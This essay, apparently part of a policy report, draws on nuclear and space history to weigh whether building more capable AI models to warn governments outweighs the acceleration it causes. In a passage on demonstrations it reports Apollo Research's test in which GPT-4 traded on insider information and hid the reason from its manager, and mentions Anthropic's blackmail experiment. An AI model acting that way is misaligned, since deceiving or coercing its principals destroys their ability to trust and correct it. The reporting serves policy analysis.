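In both cases governments held back from what had visibly hurt people, such as dropping bombs on cities or testing them in the open air, but they kept the weapons and went on improving them. When they mainly saw a rival's power, as the Americans did in 1949, they were more likely to build something stronger. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to warn governments by demonstration, because the most lasting restraint came only after people had suffered.

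### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Zaidi and Dafoe studied this history for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. One encouraging lesson is that when a new technology is frightening enough, governments can seriously consider ideas that would normally seem naive, such as international ownership of uranium mines. But they warn that this is a single case, and that a different decision or accident might have changed the outcome.

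They also list several differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments paid for the early nuclear programmes and kept them secret, so Truman could have postponed the 1952 test with a single order. Private companies do most of the work on AI, and much of the technology is public. There was no commercial market for atomic bombs, and in the 1940s nobody knew what nuclear energy would be worth, whereas AI is already a major industry. Showing the bomb encouraged rival governments to build their own, but it didn't attract customers for a better one.

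The damage to Hiroshima was also easy for anyone to understand, while Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks of AI as "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". An official who watches a capable AI model at work may therefore be impressed without seeing any danger. Restraint is also harder to check with AI. The 1952 panel could propose a ban without inspectors because other countries would detect a hydrogen bomb test, but a company can train a dangerous AI model without producing any comparable signal.

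## What did satellites and weapon tests in space lead governments to do?

Eleven years before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, American engineers told their government what effect such a launch would have. For years, officials gave this forecast low priority. Within a year of the launch, the government had created two new agencies and committed billions of dollars to missiles and science.

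### The forecasts before Sputnik

RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946) reported a three-week study for the Army Air Forces on whether a satellite could be built. The engineers thought building one would take about five years and $150 million. They also predicted that an American satellite would "inflame the imagination of mankind" and probably have repercussions comparable to those of the atomic bomb. Nine months later, one of the engineers, James Lipp, asked readers to imagine the "consternation and admiration" Americans would feel if another country launched a satellite first.

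Wernher von Braun, who had led the design of Germany's V-2 missile and now built rockets for the US Army, made a similar argument in 1954. He proposed launching a five-pound satellite, mostly with rockets the Army already had. He warned that other countries could do the same, and that it would be a blow to American prestige if one of them did it first.

Officials first objected that satellites cost too much for what they could do. In 1948 civilian scientists advising the Defense Department agreed that a satellite was feasible, but found that neither the Navy nor the Air Force had shown a use for one that justified the expense. NASA's *Vanguard*, a history of the first official American satellite project, describes a public outcry that December, when the defence secretary mentioned in a report that the services were studying satellites. One letter-writer called the programme a defiance of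 God's will. RAND tried again in 1951 with a paper on the satellite as an "instrument of political strategy". In NASA's judgement, most of the officials who read it didn't see the point until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957.

In May 1955 the National Security Council approved a small scientific satellite as part of the International Geophysical Year, a research programme planned for 1957 and 1958. Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* quotes the policy paper's forecast of "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whichever country launched first. President Eisenhower's advisers accepted this forecast, but they cared more that the satellite should not delay long-range missiles and that it should help establish that satellites could legally fly over other countries.

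A committee then had to choose between von Braun's modified Army missile and a Navy design based on a research rocket. Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space* argues that the Navy won because its rocket looked more peaceful and von Braun had worked for the Nazis. In the more complicated account in NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan*, three members preferred the Navy's plan, which had much better scientific instruments, and two preferred the Army's. Two others sided with the larger group, saying they weren't missile experts, and an eighth, who reportedly favoured the Army, was ill. The chairman, who had voted for the Army, later said that some members disliked using a descendant of a Nazi weapon but that this had little effect on the result.

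In September 1956 the Army tested a rocket that climbed 682 miles. With a working fourth stage, it could probably have put a small satellite into orbit. Before the launch, von Braun's commanding general phoned and ordered him to check in person that the fourth stage was a dummy.

The last and most specific forecast came in July 1957, when the director of the CIA told Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, that the Soviet Union would try to launch a satellite first for prestige and could probably do so that year. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, had dismissed America's scientific satellite as a "damn orange", and that month his department tightened spending limits on its military one.

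### What Sputnik produced

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Americans disagreed about how much it mattered. Time's *Project Vanguard* reported widespread resentment and a joke that the Navy's Vanguard project should be renamed Rearguard. But Newsweek found "massive indifference" in Boston, and Eisenhower said the Soviets had merely put "one small ball in the air". Invention & Technology dates the real alarm to 3 November, when the Soviets launched a second satellite that weighed six times as much and carried a dog. Five days later the new defence secretary gave von Braun permission to try to launch a satellite. The Navy's rocket exploded on the launch pad in December, and von Braun's put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958.

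McDougall's *The Heavens and the Earth* describes the government's other responses. In early 1958 the defence secretary created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run the country's space projects temporarily. That July, Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, a civilian space agency. He also asked Congress for an immediate extra $1.3 billion for defence, and another $4 billion for missiles, science and research the following year. The National Science Foundation's budget for science education rose from $17 million to $53 million. The National Defense Education Act paid for students to learn science, engineering and foreign languages.

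Sputnik helped people pass plans they already had. Attempts to put federal money into teaching had failed for years, because Southern members of Congress feared that federal funding would bring desegregation and Catholics didn't want to pay for programmes that left out their schools. A lobbyist for teachers admitted that the education bill's best hope was "that the Russians will shoot off something else". The missile programmes were also well under way, and an expert panel had in February 1955 urged Eisenhower to speed them up.

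Eisenhower tried to keep the response to Sputnik small. His first budget afterwards was only 1.5% larger than the previous one, and he limited the education programme to seven years. James Conant, who had once wanted to use the atomic bomb to teach the world about war, advised him against crash programmes. Conant said the missile age would need "not more Einsteins, but more Washingtons and Madisons". McDougall thinks Eisenhower slowed the growth of government but couldn't stop it, because every group that received money gave others a reason to ask for some.

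Sputnik was good evidence that the Soviet Union could build large rockets, but poor evidence of how many missiles it had. Americans began to argue about that number, and politicians accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap". According to Hall, Eisenhower knew the charge was false but wouldn't rebut it because he wanted to keep his spy flights secret. In 1961 American spy satellites confirmed that the Soviets had far fewer missiles than people had feared. Sputnik had got officials to act quickly, but partly on a mistaken idea of the threat.

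The United States may also have sped up the Soviet satellite program. According to NASA's *Announcement of first artificial satellite*, Eisenhower "fired the starter's gun" in the race to launch a satellite when the United States announced its plans in July 1955. Within days Leonid Sedov, a leading Soviet scientist, told reporters that his country would launch one too. But Moscow radio had already reported that a team was working on a satellite, so the announcement probably added urgency to an existing project.

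### The right to fly overhead

Sputnik helped establish that satellites may pass over other countries without permission, a rule Eisenhower's advisers had wanted for years. Aircraft need permission to enter another country's airspace, and in the early 1950s nobody knew whether satellites did too. In 1950 Paul Kecskemeti of RAND suggested finding out with a harmless experimental satellite that would orbit above the equator, avoiding Soviet territory. If no country objected, America would have a precedent for satellites with cameras.

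Eisenhower badly wanted such satellites because he feared a surprise nuclear attack. In July 1955 he proposed that the two countries let each other photograph their territory from the air, but the Soviets refused. They then sent Sputnik over dozens of countries without asking permission, and no government protested. Four days after the launch, Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". By the end of 1959 a United Nations committee had accepted that countries could launch satellites for peaceful purposes regardless of whose territory the satellites crossed.

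This rule allowed something instead of forbidding it, and it suited both countries. Eisenhower also held back weapons to protect it. A week after talking with him, Quarles told Air Force officers to stop planning satellites that could carry nuclear bombs. Two generals objected that the Soviets might build them anyway, but Quarles didn't change his mind. His order is a rare case of restraint before anyone had demonstrated the weapon.

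### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. President Kennedy wanted a treaty to ban nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union had resumed testing the year before and, according to the Stimson Center, his more hawkish advisers pressed him to respond with a show of strength. Smithsonian Magazine's *Going Nuclear Over the Pacific* reports that people protested from Tokyo to London, while hotels in Hawaii held rooftop parties for guests to watch the explosion.

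At that height there is almost no air to carry a blast wave, so nobody on the ground felt anything. But radiation from the bomb knocked electrons loose in the upper atmosphere, and their movement created an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that drives currents through long wires. The pulse put out hundreds of street lights and cut off telephones in Hawaii, hundreds of miles away. It was much larger than scientists had expected, according to Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime*.

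The damage in space was worse. The earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in a belt around the planet, and satellites had to fly through it. The belt was stronger than scientists had predicted and lasted at least ten years, according to National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space*. The American Physical Society (APS) reports that the explosion damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit, including Britain's first satellite, a Soviet one and several American ones. Telstar, which relayed the first live television across the Atlantic, went into orbit the day after the explosion and still suffered radiation damage.

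The Americans cancelled a test planned for an even greater height, but that autumn both countries exploded more nuclear weapons high above the earth. They did not ban tests in space until the 1963 test-ban treaty. Starfish Prime was probably a minor cause of the treaty compared with fallout and the Cuban missile crisis, and negotiators had discussed including space before 1962. But the damaged satellites gave both countries a practical reason to keep the ban on tests in space, and nobody is known to have exploded a nuclear weapon there since.

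The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit or station them anywhere else in space. It also makes space free for every country to explore and use, which turned Eisenhower's precedent into law. Starfish Prime showed what a bomb in orbit could do to everyone's satellites, but the two superpowers had little use for such bombs anyway. RAND's engineers had ruled out satellites as weapons carriers in 1946, and by the 1960s both countries had missiles that could reach their targets within about half an hour. The treaty permits those missiles, even though they pass through space. It also doesn't forbid shooting down a satellite with a conventional weapon.

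### Shooting down satellites

The United States, China, India and Russia have all since destroyed satellites of their own. In the Chinese, Indian and Russian tests below, a missile fired from the ground hit the satellite and left debris moving fast enough to wreck another spacecraft. The higher the debris, the longer it stays up, because there is less air to slow it down.

| Test | Height | Debris tracked | How long it lasted |
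|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | About 860 km | More than 3,000 pieces | Much of it for decades |
| India, March 2019 | About 280 km | More than 100 pieces | About three years |
| Russia, November 2021 | About 480 km | More than 1,500 pieces | Mostly a few years |

China's test did the most lasting harm, including to the safety of China's own satellites, but other governments didn't respond with restraint. Thirteen months later the United States shot down one of its own failing satellites, saying the fuel on board was dangerous. India went on to develop the weapon it tested in 2019, though it chose a low target so that the debris would fall quickly.

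After Russia's test, the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their capsules. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all countries to make the same promise. Of the three countries whose tests had prompted the resolution, China and Russia voted against it and India abstained.

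By the end of 2023, 37 countries had promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, but most of them had never had a weapon that could do so. The promise covers tests of only one type of missile, and countries can still own these missiles or disable satellites in other ways. As of 2026, no treaty bans such tests, and a UN working group on weapons in space is due to continue until 2028.

### Does shared damage explain the restraint?

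Sputnik harmed nobody, and the American government responded mainly by spending money to catch up. Starfish Prime and Russia's 2021 test endangered the satellites or crews of several countries, including the country that ran the test, and some restraint followed. These two cases fit the idea that governments hold back when a technology hurts everyone. China's test doesn't, because it left more debris than the other two combined, yet fifteen years passed before any government promised to stop such tests.

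What governments had to give up explains their decisions at least as much. The United States had shot down satellites in 1985 and 2008, so by 2022 it had little to gain from another test, and it had more satellites to lose than any other country. In 1967, the superpowers agreed not to put bombs in orbit that neither needed. Countries that still wanted to develop an anti-satellite weapon, or relied less on satellites, were slower to renounce testing even though the debris threatened them too.

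Governments have known since 1962 that any nuclear explosion in low orbit would be what The Space Review calls "a disaster for the entire world". Yet in 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on countries not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit.

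## Can governments be warned without a stronger model?

For eleven years before Sputnik, American engineers wrote reports telling officials what a satellite would do, and got little response. People who want to warn governments about AI can do more than write reports, even if they never train a model. They can argue in person, demonstrate existing models, arrange for developers to report what they find, or run their own tests on the models.

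| Route | What it can prove | Whose help it needs | How it could speed up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing in person | That informed people are worried, and why | Officials willing to meet | By convincing officials that they must win a race |
| Demonstrating an existing model | What today's models do in the case shown | Nobody's, if the model is on sale | By advertising the model |
| Confidential reports | What a developer has found in an unreleased model | The developer's and a competent agency's | By telling rivals what is possible, if they see the reports |
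| Outside testing | How well a model does on a fixed set of tasks | The developer's, for an unreleased model | By giving developers scores to beat |

All of these options carry much less risk of accelerating AI development than training a new frontier model, because none of them creates a more capable system.

### Arguing in person

ControlAI, a group that campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligent AI, has used briefings to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to support a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes giving 140 first briefings to parliamentarians or their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. MPs and staff who saw the statement early on said nobody would sign it because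 it included the word "extinction". The first ten supporters were the hardest to persuade. Once 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing the campaigners to colleagues.

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counts 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, and estimates that nearly half of the politicians who met the group without already supporting it went on to sign. About three staff did the work. lgonza discloses belonging to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, so the favourable comparisons with other campaigns deserve some caution.

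The signatures are evidence against the premise that governments discount abstract warnings. But signing a statement is easy for a backbencher, and no law had followed by May. The most concrete result was a proposed amendment, co-sponsored by eleven MPs, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered it. Ministers were also much harder to reach than backbenchers. lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI. Ahmed (2026) reports that by July, politicians in London increasingly thought AI should be formally recognized as a national and global security threat.

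García Martínez thinks that deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development made legislators more receptive to ControlAI's campaigners. On this view, legislators were already partly persuaded because of other companies' releases before the campaigners arrived.

American advocates have found large gaps in officials' knowledge. One advocate quoted by García Martínez met a member of Congress in early 2025 who didn't know that people can't readily see how a language model reaches its answers, and a district office director who wanted help explaining what a data centre is. A conversation can fill such gaps in a way that a more powerful model wouldn't. Another advocate, who had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in mid-2023, found that many of them wanted to see draft legislation. Halfway through a briefing, a British parliamentarian asked García Martínez, "Alright, but what can I do about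 it?" An official who has just watched an alarming demonstration could ask the same thing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), once mainly a technical research group, now concentrates on telling the public and policymakers bluntly that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. It wants governments to halt frontier development worldwide, so building a frontier model to make its case would contradict its own goal. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings that *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits to ControlAI's work.

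*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) instead recommends reaching the public through nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. ControlAI's signatures are good evidence that politicians will accept a blunt warning, but we can't tell from them whether a milder one would have done better.

### Demonstrating models that already exist

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI systems, showed GPT-4 playing a stock trader at an imaginary company. The model received an inside tip, traded on it, and hid the reason for the trade from its manager. GPT-4 had been available since March, so the demonstration did not advance AI capabilities.

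CivAI, an American non-profit, offers live software demonstrations instead of research papers. Its staff have presented to a group of state lawmakers studying AI regulation and testified to a Texas House committee, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. Michael Moore, information security chief at the Arizona secretary of state's office, gave CivAI's demonstration to election officials in the state's 15 counties. He told Pluribus News, "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you", and said that many more people now say "Oh wow, I really get it now".

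Moore's remarks are the best available evidence that a demonstration can get through to officials, but they are one enthusiast's impression. Election officials are also an easy audience, because deepfakes threaten the elections they already have a duty to protect. Someone who sees a deepfake learns nothing about whether a future model might escape human control. Apollo's demonstration was more relevant to that question, but it relied on a scenario that researchers had written to put the model under pressure.

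Demonstrators can lose officials' trust by staging or exaggerating what they show. An official who later learns that researchers picked the one alarming result out of hundreds may feel tricked and ignore the next warning, even if it is true. Anthropic's blackmail experiment, which also took place at a fictional company, is open to the same suspicion. An artificial test can still be honest, as crash tests are, but the demonstrator should explain how often the behaviour occurred, whether the instructions encouraged it, and whether the usual safeguards were on. García Martínez similarly tells advocates, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." Some officials suspected hype even about Mythos, though a British government body had tested its abilities.

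### Does seeing a demonstration change people's minds?

No published experiment appears to have measured whether officials change their views on AI risk after seeing a demonstration. Researchers have studied how officials react to other kinds of information and how vivid material affects the public.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that sent emails to about 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. Each legislator was randomly assigned to receive a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man because of facial recognition, expert facts, or, in the control group, only background on the organisation behind the emails. Stories raised engagement, measured by clicks and by webinar registration and attendance, by 30% over the control group, and facts did just as well. The experiment didn't measure legislators'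 opinions.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. The timing fits the idea that a working system alerts officials, but ChatGPT also brought heavy news coverage and expert warnings. The survey can't separate the effect of seeing the system from the effect of reading about it.

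An experiment with the public offers a limited comparison between reading about AI and dealing with it directly. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises the work of Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, who gave paid tasks to more than 1,500 workers. They told some workers that an algorithm had chosen their task and others that a manager had. Days later, both groups held similar views on whether governments should use AI to make decisions. Reading eight short expert comments about AI did change workers' views. Those who read mostly critical comments were 8 percentage points less likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction than workers who had read nothing about AI. Reading about AI thus changed views more than dealing with it did, though an algorithm that assigns tasks is much less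 striking than a model that breaks into computers.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a vivid demonstration. Some participants spent about six minutes writing a story, with help from an existing language model, about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. In the first study, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, other participants read an expert's story or used the same software to write about something unrelated.

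Compared with reading the expert's story, writing a personal one made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in the first study and 0.38 in the second. An effect of that size would move an average person to about the 64th percentile of the comparison group. But making a risk feel close doesn't reliably change what people want done about it. The effects on policy views varied much more, from 0.16 standard deviations for science funding to 0.54 for satellites, or roughly the 56th and 71st percentiles. On science funding, the difference from people who had written about something unrelated wasn't statistically significant.

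An ordinary talk can also change people's estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of a Harvard audience before and after a talk and Q&A by Soares, MIRI's president. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both times, and by 12 percentage points among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the study, so the figures are only suggestive.

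*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that written warnings had mixed effects. After reading articles about catastrophic risks, 97 Americans were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. The drop in confidence matters to anyone who uses warnings to win support for testing bodies, but it is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading.

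Newcomers tended to change their views most, at Harvard and in the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues. If officials are similar, a demonstration will most affect those who have heard little about AI, and an ordinary briefing may be enough for them.

### Confidential reports to government

Developers can also report their findings to officials privately. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give governments information about current and upcoming training runs, safety tests, accidents and near misses. They would also report any sign that a model had gained dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking or biology. An agency could then ask for more tests, consult its own experts or change the rules. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly record harm that has already happened, while these reports could reach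 officials before a model's release.

If a report stayed inside government, customers and investors would learn nothing from it, but rivals might see some of the findings. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information about risks, but not commercially sensitive details of training, with any developer that contributes its own information. This would give companies a reason to take part, but competitors could also learn from a report of a new hacking ability that such a model is possible.

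The scheme relies on companies to look for dangers and describe them honestly. A company may play down a finding if it fears delay, or exaggerate it if it is about to raise money. The agency needs enough expertise to notice either, as well as good security, legal authority and independence. Kolt and colleagues call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop. When Amodei summarised Anthropic's unpublished biology study for senators in 2023, the senators had no government AI testing institute to check it.

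### Outside testing and the need for models to test

CAISI, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute can check companies' claims about their models by running their own tests, and can reveal trends by repeating those tests. When Mythos appeared, the British institute could tell officials how quickly models' hacking skills had improved. That trend is better evidence of where AI is heading than one impressive demonstration, and it came from models that companies had built for their own reasons.

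Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but testing one before release requires the developer's consent or a law that compels access. For most countries, it may also depend on a foreign government. In July 2026, researchers told British MPs that the UK can't rely on continued access to the most advanced AI, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A Commons committee warned the same week that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies". In June, for example, an American order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. British testers who lost access could still warn about AI in general, but they couldn't examine the models that mattered most.

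People who favour building stronger models as a warning can reply that evaluators can test only models that have been built, and non-profits can demonstrate only those they have access to. If every cautious developer stopped scaling, officials would depend on what less cautious developers chose to show them. The point about testing is fair, since nobody could have measured Mythos's hacking skills before Mythos existed.

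But the point supports giving officials and evaluators early access to models that companies are already building, and doesn't justify building another model to warn people. The warning about Mythos came from examining a model that Anthropic had wanted anyway. If several companies are about to reach a new level of capability, evaluators need access to one of their models. A developer who builds such a model to alert officials when nobody is about to reach that level brings the danger closer.

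The reply is more convincing when a rival works in secret or refuses outside testing, because officials might then learn something from a similar model they can examine. Even so, evaluators may not need a new model. Reasoning models do better with more time, so testers can get a rough preview of later models by letting a current one work for longer.

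## When is an early demonstration worth the speed-up it causes?

Some warnings require building a more capable model. Doing so can alert governments earlier, but it also speeds up AI development, which leaves them less time to prepare. People who disagree about whether this is worthwhile often assume very different amounts of time gained and lost, so it helps to estimate both.

### A simple model

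Preparation time is the interval between the date when a government has adequate rules and the date when dangerous AI systems arrive. Suppose a demonstration has a probability p of bringing the rules forward by G months. Suppose it also brings the dangerous systems forward by A months, whether or not officials respond. If they respond, the government gains G − A months. If they don't, it loses A months. On average:

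expected change in preparation time = pG − A

Suppose, for illustration, that a demonstration has a 30% chance of success (p) and that success would gain 24 months (G). The expected gain, pG, is 7.2 months. After subtracting the acceleration it causes (A), a demonstration that causes 6 months of acceleration gains 1.2 months on average, while one that causes 12 months loses 4.8. The developer breaks even when p equals A divided by G, so it needs a 25% chance of success in the first case and a 50% chance in the second.

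The average gain of 1.2 months comes from a gamble with a 30% chance of gaining 18 months and a 70% chance of losing six. Whether such a gamble is worth taking depends partly on when the rules would arrive without the demonstration. Suppose they would arrive six months too late. A demonstration that causes 12 months of acceleration makes matters worse on average, but it raises the chance of having rules in time from zero to 30%. If the rules were going to arrive six months early, the same demonstration would create a 70% chance that they came too late. People who expect governments to act too late therefore have more reason to gamble than people who expect them to act in time.

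### What the model leaves out

Governments sometimes repeal their rules, as happened with Biden's executive order on AI. If they do so before dangerous systems arrive, the only benefit of having started early is whatever survives, such as the testing institutes.

A government's response can also do harm. Officials who see a powerful AI model and decide to race may bring dangerous systems closer without adding any protection. The model of this trade-off is too optimistic because it only covers failures in which officials ignore the demonstration.

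A demonstration may make rivals more careful or less careful. Sutskever expects frightening systems to make companies cooperate on safety, but a company that learns it is behind may instead cut its testing. In some formal models of technology races, revealing capabilities is the more dangerous choice only when even a small lead almost guarantees winning.

Finally, the model counts every month equally. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, thinks later months are worth more. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he guessed that an extra day of technical safety work while AI systems are very powerful would be worth about two days in 2023. He thought policy work had already gained value in the same way, because governments respond largely to what AI can do. On this view, a developer could reduce the total time available and still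 do some good if it lengthened the period just before the danger.

### Would someone else have scaled anyway?

The most common argument that an early demonstration causes little speed-up is that if one developer holds back, another will soon build the same thing. Rethink Priorities' estimate for GPT-3 supports this to some extent. It suggests that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have built a similar model about six months later than OpenAI did.

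Hao, however, concluded that even in Silicon Valley, no company except OpenAI put money into scaling without conditions until after ChatGPT. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got $1 billion for such a project without explaining exactly what it would produce and what use that would have.

Remmelt Ellen, a critic from within the AI safety movement, builds on Hao's account in an openly one-sided essay, arguing that Amodei and his colleagues removed most of the obstacles to a product like ChatGPT by scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3 and publishing the scaling laws. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought such a product forward by at least a few years.

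The best reply to Hao and Ellen is that rivals didn't need unqualified sums. Chips were getting cheaper, larger models already worked better, and companies could have scaled a step at a time. Within seven months of GPT-3, and long before ChatGPT, DeepMind had trained a better model. But this reply may concede too much, because a defender of OpenAI who argued along these lines soon after GPT-3 came out put the delay at "a handful of years" at most. That upper limit is several times the 7.2 months that the demonstration gains in the invented example.

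If others would have scaled anyway, G is also lower, which people who make this argument tend to overlook. If a rival would have released a similar model six months later, officials would have had a similar shock then. G is therefore closer to six months than to 24. With G at six months and p at 0.3, the demonstration gains only 1.8 months, before subtracting the acceleration. To gain more, the first developer has to do something the rival wouldn't, such as briefing officials candidly while withholding the model.

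The AI safety company Conjecture argues in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that even small accelerations matter. It says progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so a small gain now can have large effects later. It adds that if every safety researcher excused a contribution because it was small, the contributions would quickly add up.

Speed-ups do add up, but the argument from exponential growth is weaker than it looks. If AI's capability doubles every six months, a one-off gain of 10% brings every later milestone forward by about 25 days, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. A developer loses more time than that only by making growth itself faster, for instance by attracting investors and rivals.

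Christiano also complains that critics attribute big accelerations to so many papers, products and people that together these would explain far more variation in the pace of progress than there is.

### Does scaling early make progress slower later?

A developer might also accelerate progress less than it seems to, because part of the speed-up is offset by slower progress later. Altman used this argument about hardware overhang, or idle computing capacity, in 2023.

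Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day in 2023, through better language-model agents (systems that use a language model to carry out a task in steps), would later slow it by half a day. Later investment would achieve less because developers would already have made the easy improvements. If half of the 12-month acceleration in the invented example were offset in this way, A would fall to six months and the loss of 4.8 months would become a gain of 1.2 months.

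That would settle many arguments, but the figure is hard to apply to building a bigger model. Christiano was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 for agents, which had received little investment compared with the models themselves. He thought the average across all kinds of progress must be zero, and he put the figure for more or better chips well below zero, meaning that speeding up chip production leads to further lost time later.

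He doesn't recommend deliberate acceleration either. He was tentatively positive about better agents, but strongly discouraged anyone from working on them as a way to improve safety. He thinks the overhang in OpenAI's early years was real, and that reducing it did more good than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. But he thinks the speed-up did greater harm in other ways, including by leaving the safety field less time to grow.

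Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, reject the argument altogether in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* (2025). They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computers might be clever enough to design better algorithms and chips, and thousands of faster AIs could soon follow. And if training takes more computing power than running the finished model, developers will have an overhang as soon as training ends, because they can use the same chips to run many copies.

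Altman's behaviour damaged the argument further. As Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, someone worried about a surplus of computing power should not be trying to create much more of it. Ellen adds that developers who use more chips also encourage manufacturers to make more, as Nvidia did. Chips in constant use are by definition not an overhang, as a defender could point out, but they still bring powerful systems closer, and Christiano considers them among the worst things to speed up.

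In comments to Altman on a draft of the 2023 essay, Soares doubted that releasing models gradually would give policymakers useful time, because it wouldn't smooth out the sharp changes Soares expected near the end. Soares also thought the field could spend many years catching up on safety if work on capabilities stopped.

The earlier stages can be useful even if the last one is sudden, because a government that has already set up a testing body, hired experts and passed laws is better prepared for the jump. Soares's objection is stronger if those preparations address a different danger. Trump's June 2026 order, for example, deals with hacking and would do little about a system that escaped human control.

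The blogger Scott Alexander treats all these arguments as proposals to use up time now in order to have more of it later. In Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), they work only under three conditions:

- The time given up now really does buy time later.
- A little time later is worth a lot of time now.
- Companies and governments behave well when the dangerous period comes.

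Alexander doubted all of them. OpenAI's lead with GPT had lasted only months, and safety researchers said they already had plenty to study. One told Alexander that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

Alexander also noticed that OpenAI wasn't following its own advice. A company that wanted society to adapt gradually would release a model and wait for people to adjust before releasing another. Instead, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot and released GPT-4, all within four months. Some people defend this pace by arguing that slower releases would have let everyone get used to AI without becoming alarmed. That may be right, but it concedes that the releases weren't gradual, and a developer can't easily use the same models both to alarm people and to help them adapt gradually.

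### From large developers to small ones

Officials may have time to act even after a dangerous capability exists, because most people can't yet build it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why with a simple model in which better chips give a developer more computation per dollar and better algorithms give more performance per unit of computation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

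As costs fall, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect). The company that spends the most therefore keeps finding new capabilities first, even while smaller developers reproduce its old ones. Before a harmful capability reaches malicious or irresponsible people, governments can build defences or restrict its spread. Pilz and colleagues call this interval a "critical period".

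Acceleration is less harmful if misuse by small groups is the main worry, because officials can learn about a capability from the large developer before it spreads. But a developer that scales sooner also makes the capability spread sooner. This gives officials more time to respond only if the developer increases its lead over small developers, or if officials hear about the capability sooner after it is developed.

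The period can also end abruptly. Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing a model's parameters lets others skip the cost of training and can't be undone. Theft of the parameters has much the same effect. On tasks with a natural limit on performance, the leaders soon run out of room to improve and smaller developers catch up. Rival frontier labs spend enough to catch up much sooner, within weeks in the case of Mythos. There is no such period if the danger is that a large developer loses control of its own model.

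Pilz and colleagues use their model to argue that governments should oversee the biggest developers and require them to share information. Their argument is a good reason to show officials a new model promptly, but not a reason to build one sooner.

### Will officials ever agree that it is time?

A has been the subject of most arguments so far. Yudkowsky has a well-known argument that p is low, because no event will persuade everyone that the time has come to act.

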